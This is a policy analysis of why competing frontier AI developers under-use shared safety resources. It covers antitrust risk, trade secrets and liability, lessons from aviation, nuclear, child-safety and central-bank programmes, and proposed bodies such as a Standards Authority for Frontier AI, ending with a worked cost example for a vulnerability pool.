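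On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are false. They cite Amodei's remark about waivers as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. These are allegations, but they give company lawyers a reason to advise against publicly asking for clarity. The lawsuit also supports Amodei's concern about legal risk, at least for a slowdown, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone would sue over sharing a jailbreak.

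Enforcers from both parties have been sceptical of an exemption. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", or building barriers to new competitors. He also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said AI has no exemption from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern.

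Outside lawyers mostly agree. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most rejected an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business-review letters. One objected even to letting the agencies weigh safety against lost competition, arguing that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it and that advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

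Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But a vote to open debate on the Senate's bill failed 50 to 46 in July, and on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) was still describing changes that members wanted in the year-end bill. By October, AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). That request may make the narrow exemption harder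 to pass, because opponents can treat the two as a single campaign.

Companies have continued to coordinate some safety measures with government involvement. On 3 December, six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines cover how the companies monitor their models, not when they release them. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies can't claim that a law required them to act together.

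### Project Glasswing and smaller rivals

Some smaller technology companies fear that an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A safety arrangement can harm outsiders even if its members never discuss prices. If the leading developers persuaded customers to accept only models that had passed a $2 million test, the fee would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million. If the members also wrote the test, they could choose tasks on which their own models do well.

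Critics' most concrete example is Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic lets members use its Mythos model to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a version that Anthropic described as far more capable than any public system. An April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could breach section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

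Anthropic has a plausible reason for the restriction. A model that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so open access could defeat the purpose of the consortium. Under the rule of reason, a court would look at whether the limits fit that purpose. Excluding an applicant that can't keep the model secure would fit it well, but excluding a competent security company because it competes with a member would not. Critics could accept that the danger is real and still show that the restriction excludes more companies than it has to.

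The objection applies less to sharing a warning after the fact. A forum could send a jailbreak report to a non-member without giving it access to anyone's model, and the members would lose little commercially. Security is a weaker reason to exclude small developers from such an exchange if they can protect what they receive.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

An antitrust exemption would not remove other legal risks. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, the division of liability between partners, export controls and state AI laws among the issues companies would face in coordinating a slowdown. Several of these also arise when companies exchange information.

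US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing it under a confidentiality agreement normally preserves the protection, but the owner then depends on its competitors to honor the agreement. A useful jailbreak report may have to describe how a filter works, revealing a method that took months to develop.

The recipient also takes a risk. If its engineers read the report and later build a similar filter, the sender may accuse them of copying, even if they thought of it independently. A cautious company might let only a few security staff see shared material, which would protect it in a dispute but keep the information from the people best able to use it. The Forum's rule that recipients may use information only for safety or security reduces the sender's risk more than the recipient's, because building a better filter is a safety use.

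Reports of accidents can also become evidence. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and often from third parties. Suppose a developer sends five competitors a report that its model helped someone break into a hospital's network. If the hospital sues, its lawyers may obtain the report from any of the six companies. If the developer's lawyers wrote the report, sending it to competitors may remove the confidentiality that normally protects legal advice.

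Suppose one of the five has the same flaw, reads the warning and does nothing for two months, and an attacker exploits the flaw in that time. The warning would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew. The plaintiff would have a harder case if nobody at the company had opened it, although deliberately ignoring warnings could look bad to a jury. Liability can therefore discourage companies from using a pool as well as from contributing to it. Congress anticipated this in the 2015 cyber act, under which receiving a threat indicator creates no duty to act on it. The consumers' September complaint contains no internal documents, but if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could ask for records of what the companies told each other.

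### Testing the claim that law is the obstacle

The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines and without any exemption from competition law for AI. Competition law therefore didn't prevent them from agreeing to share. It may still have delayed and narrowed the agreement, but nobody outside the companies knows what their lawyers advised leaving out.

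The number of participants in Automated Indicator Sharing fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, even though they had an antitrust exemption and protection from liability. Without those protections, more might have left or never joined. But the law didn't change during those years, so it can't explain why participation fell when it did.

Competition law can't explain all of the low use of shared safety resources. Downloading Inspect or running a published test involves no agreement with a competitor, so section 1 can't be a developer's reason for not doing so. The law is a better explanation where companies would have to reveal unreleased models or future plans. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though protecting trade secrets would have led them to the same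 choice.

The most direct evidence for a legal obstacle comes from people familiar with the exchange on copied models, who said that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting it. Their companies were seeking guidance at the time and had an interest in making that claim. The business associations that say the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty are lobbying to extend the 2015 cyber act. Enforcers who say that no exemption is needed also have an interest, since an exemption would reduce their discretion.

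If Congress passes the Banks–Schiff exemption, the Forum could find out who is right by counting the warnings its members sent in the year before the change and the year after. It would need separate counts for exempted subjects, such as biological threats, and for other safety problems. If warnings on exempted subjects rose from 100 to 160 while the others rose from 50 to 55, general growth of 10% would account for 10 of the 60 extra warnings, and the exemption probably caused much of the rest. If both groups grew by 10%, lawyers' fears about antitrust had probably not held members back.

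## Design features of well-used pools, and designs proposed for AI

Organisations left Automated Indicator Sharing despite its legal protection. Four programmes outside AI have done better: a reporting system for pilots, a peer-review body for nuclear plants, a method of recognising known images of child abuse, and a series of central-bank loan auctions. Pilots and banks had each been wary of an earlier scheme with the same purpose, so those two cases are especially useful for identifying which features matter.

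### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach those at TWA.

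The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who reported their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Within months the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

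A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts with flying or air traffic experience read the report and can call the reporter if something is unclear. They then return the strip, keep no record of the name, and remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

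The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed a report. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation. But under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it imposes no fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. This limited immunity protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless.

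NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has recently received around 100,000 a year, about two million in total. Some of this growth has other explanations. Air traffic has increased, reporting online is easier than by post, and airlines forward reports from their own internal programmes. Many pilots also file mainly to protect themselves, so a large share of the reports describe minor slips. The change of recipient from the FAA to NASA in 1976 is better evidence that the recipient matters, because pilots had already been promised immunity before it. But the FAA's own programme lasted less than a year, and reporting to it might have grown with time.

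The system also takes reports from individuals, who don't need their employer's permission. A confidential channel for engineers at AI companies would likewise let them report without company approval, though the intermediary would have to remove trade secrets as well as names.

### Peer review of nuclear plants

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every US company that ran a nuclear plant, because another accident could have ended public tolerance of all their plants. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the year was over. Joseph Rees's history of INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

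About every two years INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies. They spend about two weeks watching operators at work and examining records. INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 (the best) to 5. The chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company with a bad grade pays more.

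Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, but a company that left would have trouble insuring its plant. Results at the plants are therefore more informative than membership. INPO's president, James Ellis, said in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none.

Factors other than INPO also contributed to that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and owners had a growing financial interest in keeping plants running without interruption. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, after utilities sold plants to companies that had to compete in electricity markets.

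Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and senior executives left. Private criticism appears to have worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would act.

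Nuclear operators could open their plants to each other partly because most sold electricity in separate regions and so hardly competed. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but warned in *Deep Water* (2011) that oil companies would worry more about revealing proprietary methods to competitors. AI developers are closer to oil companies in this respect. Elon Musk nevertheless proposed in September 2026 that rival laboratories test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If they try it, an independent body could employ most of the reviewers and hold the detailed findings, so that a rival's engineers would see less.

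### Matching known images of child abuse

An ordinary digital fingerprint of a file changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which tolerates small changes. The program converts a picture to shades of grey, scales it to a standard size, divides it into a grid, and records how brightness varies within each square. Resizing or compressing the picture barely changes the resulting numbers. An online platform can compare the numbers for each new upload with a list of fingerprints from images that analysts have identified as child abuse.

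The program takes little money or effort to integrate. Microsoft provides it free to qualifying organisations, platforms don't need their own collections of illegal images, and reviewing a match takes far less judgement than assessing an unfamiliar picture. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, maintains a list of fingerprints and receives the companies' reports.

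NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, not all of which came from automatic matches. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp sent about 30.7 million of the reports, or 85%. Of the more than 1,600 companies that had registered to report, only 245 did so that year, although some of the others may have found nothing to report.

The totals also include many copies of the same material. Meta examined what it had reported in October and November 2020 and found that over 90% was the same as, or visually similar to, material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the material reported in those two months. In 2024 the total fell to 20.5 million reports, partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about a single event. Those reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents.

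US law requires platforms to report apparent child-abuse material once they know about it, with heavy fines for failing to do so, but doesn't require them to search for it. This could have discouraged matching, because a company that never looks has less to report. The duty to report can't by itself explain why Meta searches so much, since Apple is under the same law and made only 267 reports in 2023. Their services differ, however, and Apple had abandoned a plan to scan photographs after objections about privacy. Public revulsion at the material and the lack of any commercial advantage in keeping a fingerprint private probably matter too.

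A shared list of known jailbreaks could work similarly, but less well. Rewording a prompt is far easier than disguising a photograph, and a match would show only that someone had tried a known jailbreak. Developers would get more from a test of whether the jailbreak still works on their own models.

### Auctions of emergency loans

Banks tend to avoid emergency loans from the Federal Reserve's discount window because borrowing there can make a bank look desperate. In August 2007 four of the largest US banks each borrowed $500 million from it and announced it, partly to show that healthy banks could use the window. This did little to change other banks' behaviour.

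In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning loans through a separate scheme, the Term Auction Facility. It announced a fixed sum and a date, and banks stated how much they wanted and what interest rate they would pay. The Federal Reserve accepted the highest bids first until the money ran out, and charged every winner the rate of the lowest successful bid. No bank could bid for more than a tenth of the total. Winners received the money about three days later, so a bank in immediate trouble couldn't rely on it. Because many banks borrowed at once on a date they hadn't chosen, bidding revealed little about any one of them.

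In the first auction, 93 banks bid for $61.6 billion, about three times the $20 billion on offer. Lending peaked at $493 billion in March 2009, and the auctions ended a year later. Banks borrowed much of that money because the loans were cheap. Winners of the first auction paid 4.65%, compared with 4.75% at the discount window. From late 2008 the Federal Reserve offered more than banks wanted, so they paid the minimum rate, which was also below the discount rate. Banks would therefore have preferred the auction loans even if there had been no stigma attached to the discount window.

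Price can't explain why banks borrowed at auctions that charged more than the discount window. In late September 2008, winning banks paid 3.75% when the discount window charged 2.25%. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, the difference comes to about $1.2 million. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels, Sarkar and Shrader, 2015) estimates that banks paid about 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the discount window, and 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

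The auctions and the window had the same lender and accepted the same collateral. The Federal Reserve also kept borrowers' names secret in both at the time, so confidentiality alone did not remove the stigma. The auctions differed from the window in several ways, including the fixed dates, the group of simultaneous borrowers and the delay before payment, and the evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

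### Which features have evidence behind them

The table matches eight design features to the causes of low use. "Use by default" means that members take part on a regular schedule, so none has to decide when to ask. The auctions only partly meet this definition because banks still chose whether to bid.

| Feature | Cause it addresses | Where it appears | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Exposure cost | NASA, INPO, NCMEC | Moderate: the FAA's promise of immunity needed a neutral recipient, but this is one case |
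| Confidentiality | Exposure cost, stigma | Pilots' reports, INPO grades, both kinds of Federal Reserve loan | Weak by itself: banks avoided the discount window although it kept their names secret |
| Limited immunity | Legal fear | Pilots' reports | Moderate for individuals; weak for companies |
| Access conditional on contribution | Free-riding | None of the four | Weak outside the laboratory |
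| Low integration cost | Integration cost | Image matching | Moderate: surveys and the experience of Automated Indicator Sharing agree |
| Use by default | Stigma | INPO's reviews, loan auctions | Fairly strong: banks paid more to borrow this way |
| Outside pressure | Free-riding, too little private benefit | INPO, image matching | Moderate: Peach Bottom supports it, but Apple and Meta responded very differently to one law |
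| Dedicated staff | Lack of absorptive capacity, contents that don't fit the need | NASA's analysts, INPO's review teams | Weak: no comparison varied staff alone |

All four programmes were chosen because people use them, so a feature they share isn't necessarily the reason for their success. Automated Indicator Sharing is a useful comparison because it had an intermediary, hid contributors' names and protected companies from lawsuits, yet most of its participants left. It wasn't easy to integrate, gave participants no routine occasion to use it, and had too few staff to explain why an indicator mattered. Protection may make people willing to share at all, while how much they share may depend on the work involved and how often they have occasion to use the programme.

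The features also depend on each other. NASA's promise of confidentiality is believable because its staff remove the names, and INPO's grades matter because an insurer and a regulator back them. A forum that copied only INPO's confidential meetings would have the part that is easiest to set up, without the outside backing.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with the federal agency that Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers,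 which would resemble the FAA and could block releases from its first day. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The three companies began talks before Amodei's September essay on slowing development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李's fuller account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls.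 The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The loss of federal oversight matters more than the resemblance to FINRA. Most US brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The Authority would have no such law behind it, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. According to 李, its planned work consists of:

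- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

These are mostly standards, which companies can follow or ignore, but they would make shared resources easier to use. If every developer described incidents the same way, for instance, each could more easily understand another's warnings. The Authority would become a full pool if it also ran tests for its members, but the working group hasn't decided whether it should. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think the Center lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement its work, though the two bodies' responsibilities might then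 overlap.

Membership is undecided too. The founders don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but could apply the standards to them if their models reached a level of ability set by the Authority. Some smaller companies worry because the leading developers would be deciding which of their rivals need testing. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted that new organisations of this kind solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create them simply to answer public concern.

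The choice of leaders could reassure outsiders somewhat. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not contacted all the candidates. Industry funding need not undermine such a body, since INPO's members pay for INPO. But a regulator and an insurer also take INPO's findings seriously.

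One news aggregator claims that the Authority has already launched, but none of the Authority's three founders appears to have announced this. Without confirmation from one of them, there is no good reason to believe it is more than a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the September report on which most later accounts rely, gave a launch target of the end of 2026 or early 2027. On 30 November OpenAI was still asking for common industry standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

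Pressure from governments may give the Authority a purpose. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on the same day Amodei called for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and for a federal agency or a licensed organisation to oversee risk assessments. If Congress required such audits, developers would need qualified auditors whether or not they cared about the Authority. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, the Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

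Badly designed legal duties can also discourage sharing. Australia announced on 10 November that it would require frontier developers to notify the government of incidents quickly, with significant penalties for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't cover how the government may use what companies disclose. A separate official review recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and the Australian government accepted the recommendation. The pilots' system suggests that the government should settle those protections before the first reports are due.

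The Authority would join a growing number of shared safety efforts. In November Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to early warnings and common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google would therefore belong to the Authority without having joined the Paris group, and Cohere, which did join, objects to what the Authority's founders are doing. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also supports Appia, a project to write open specifications that would let several organisations reuse the evidence from one assessment. Appia directly addresses the work of integration, but only if the Authority and the Paris signatories don't each develop their own format.

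### Ethics Nexus

The Authority would mainly set rules. In *Ethics Nexus*, Albert (2025) proposes a charity that would collect, combine and share safety research from competing organisations. He starts from how little companies publish. Only 11% of articles on AI safety in 2023 had an author from a private company.

Each piece of research would fall into one of four tiers. "Public" research would be open to everyone, "discreet" research to selected members, "hidden" research only to vetted members under strict limits, and "protected" research usually to frontier AI companies. Albert expects general ethical frameworks to be public, and techniques closely connected to a model's design to be hidden or protected. Authors would control who sees their work, except that the charity could move a dangerous paper to a more restricted tier. It couldn't make a paper more widely available without the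 author's consent.

Members would get access in proportion to what they contribute. Frontier companies that supply substantial original research would see the most, followed by smaller companies and specialist organisations, then university groups. Regulators and the public would receive edited summaries. A member that stopped contributing could drop to a lower level or lose its membership. Companies could contribute anonymously and would sign confidentiality agreements.

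Rewarding members for their contributions seems to conflict with keeping them anonymous, since somebody has to know who sent what. A trusted intermediary can solve this by keeping the record and hiding names from the other members, although this protects members less in a small group. NASA does something similar for pilots. The intermediary would also have to judge the value of each contribution, because a simple count would reward trivial papers.

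Companies could keep their research to themselves for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely. The delay reduces what they lose by revealing it, but how much of the benefit remains depends on how quickly the research goes out of date. A method that loses half its value every six months would have 50% left after six months and 12.5% after 18. A jailbreak that loses half its value every four weeks would have about 1% left after six months. The delay is therefore reasonable for research on understanding models, but it would make a warning system useless.

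Albert plans to start with fewer than ten staff and five to ten lower-tier members, and hopes to recruit frontier companies by the third year. Starting small is a sensible way to build trust, but the pool would initially lack the most valuable research. As in the contribution game, access to a nearly empty pool gives a large company no reason to contribute.

| Feature | Standards Authority | Ethics Nexus |
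|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Partly: a separate body, founded by competitors | Yes: a neutral charity |
| Confidentiality | No terms published | Yes: tiers, confidentiality agreements, anonymous contributions |
| Limited immunity | Would need a law or a regulator's agreement | Would need a law or a regulator's agreement |
| Access conditional on contribution | Undecided | Yes |
| Low integration cost | Possibly, through common rules for tests and incidents | Partly: summaries save reading, but members must still build the methods |
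| Use by default | Possibly, if members have every new model tested | No |
| Outside pressure | Growing, but no enforcement powers yet | Little: membership is voluntary |
| Dedicated staff | Planned, with no published number | Yes, but fewer than ten at first |

Ethics Nexus has more of the protective features, but the Authority is more likely to be used routinely. Automated Indicator Sharing broadly offered protection without routine use, so the Authority is the more promising way to raise take-up, provided it gets some power to enforce its standards and a fairer way to decide whom they cover.

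### A vulnerability pool for five developers

An example with invented figures shows how the features can affect one company's decision. Five developers share 120 written reports a year on weaknesses in AI models, and four of them already use the reports. The fifth expects that fixing every weakness the reports reveal in its model would be worth £600,000 a year, but its own testers would find weaknesses accounting for £350,000 of that anyway, so the pool adds £250,000 a year.

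Using the pool costs the fifth developer more than that:

- An engineer needs two days to turn each report into a test, at £800 a day. For 120 reports this comes to £192,000.
- A plaintiff might use an unheeded warning as evidence against the company. A 2% yearly chance of losing £5 million this way is an expected loss of £100,000.
- The other members might work out which weaknesses its model has. A 1% chance of losing £4 million in business is an expected loss of £40,000.

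The total is £332,000, which is £82,000 more than the developer would gain by joining, so under the take-up condition it stays out. If its test results would save each of the other four £25,000, its absence is underuse, because together they lose £100,000, more than the £82,000 it avoids losing.

| Change to the pool | Effect on the developer's position | Gain or loss from using the pool | Does it use the pool? |
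|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | −£82,000 | No |
| An intermediary hides which weaknesses each member has | +£30,000 | −£52,000 | No |
| A law halves the expected loss from lawsuits | +£50,000 | −£32,000 | No |
| Both the intermediary and the law | +£80,000 | −£2,000 | No |
| Every report comes with a ready-to-run test, which takes half a day | +£144,000 | +£62,000 | Yes |
| An insurer gives users a £100,000 discount | +£100,000 | +£18,000 | Yes |
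| Only contributors get access, and contributing costs £60,000 | −£60,000 | −£142,000 | No |

With these figures, ready-to-run tests have the most effect on the developer's decision. If each test takes three days to write, 120 tests cost £288,000. No developer would pay that to save £144,000, but the five together would save £720,000. The pool therefore needs its own staff and budget. If the members split the cost equally, each pays £57,600 and the fifth developer still has a net gain of £4,400.

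Requiring contributions in exchange for access makes the developer even less likely to use the pool at first, because it adds to the cost of a pool that already wasn't worth using. Once the reports come with tests, the same rule can work if outside money pays for the staff, because the developer would then spend £60,000 on contributing to keep a benefit of £62,000. If it also had to pay for the staff, it would leave. A new pool should therefore make its contents useful before requiring contributions, and find outside funding for the staff if it can.

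Which remedy would work depends on the figures. If the chance of a costly lawsuit were 6% instead of 2%, the developer would be £282,000 short. Ready-to-run tests alone would leave it £138,000 short, and the legal change alone would leave it £132,000 short, but the two together would put it £12,000 ahead. Before choosing a remedy, the people who run a pool would need to ask the reluctant developer how many days it spends on each report and what its lawyers fear.
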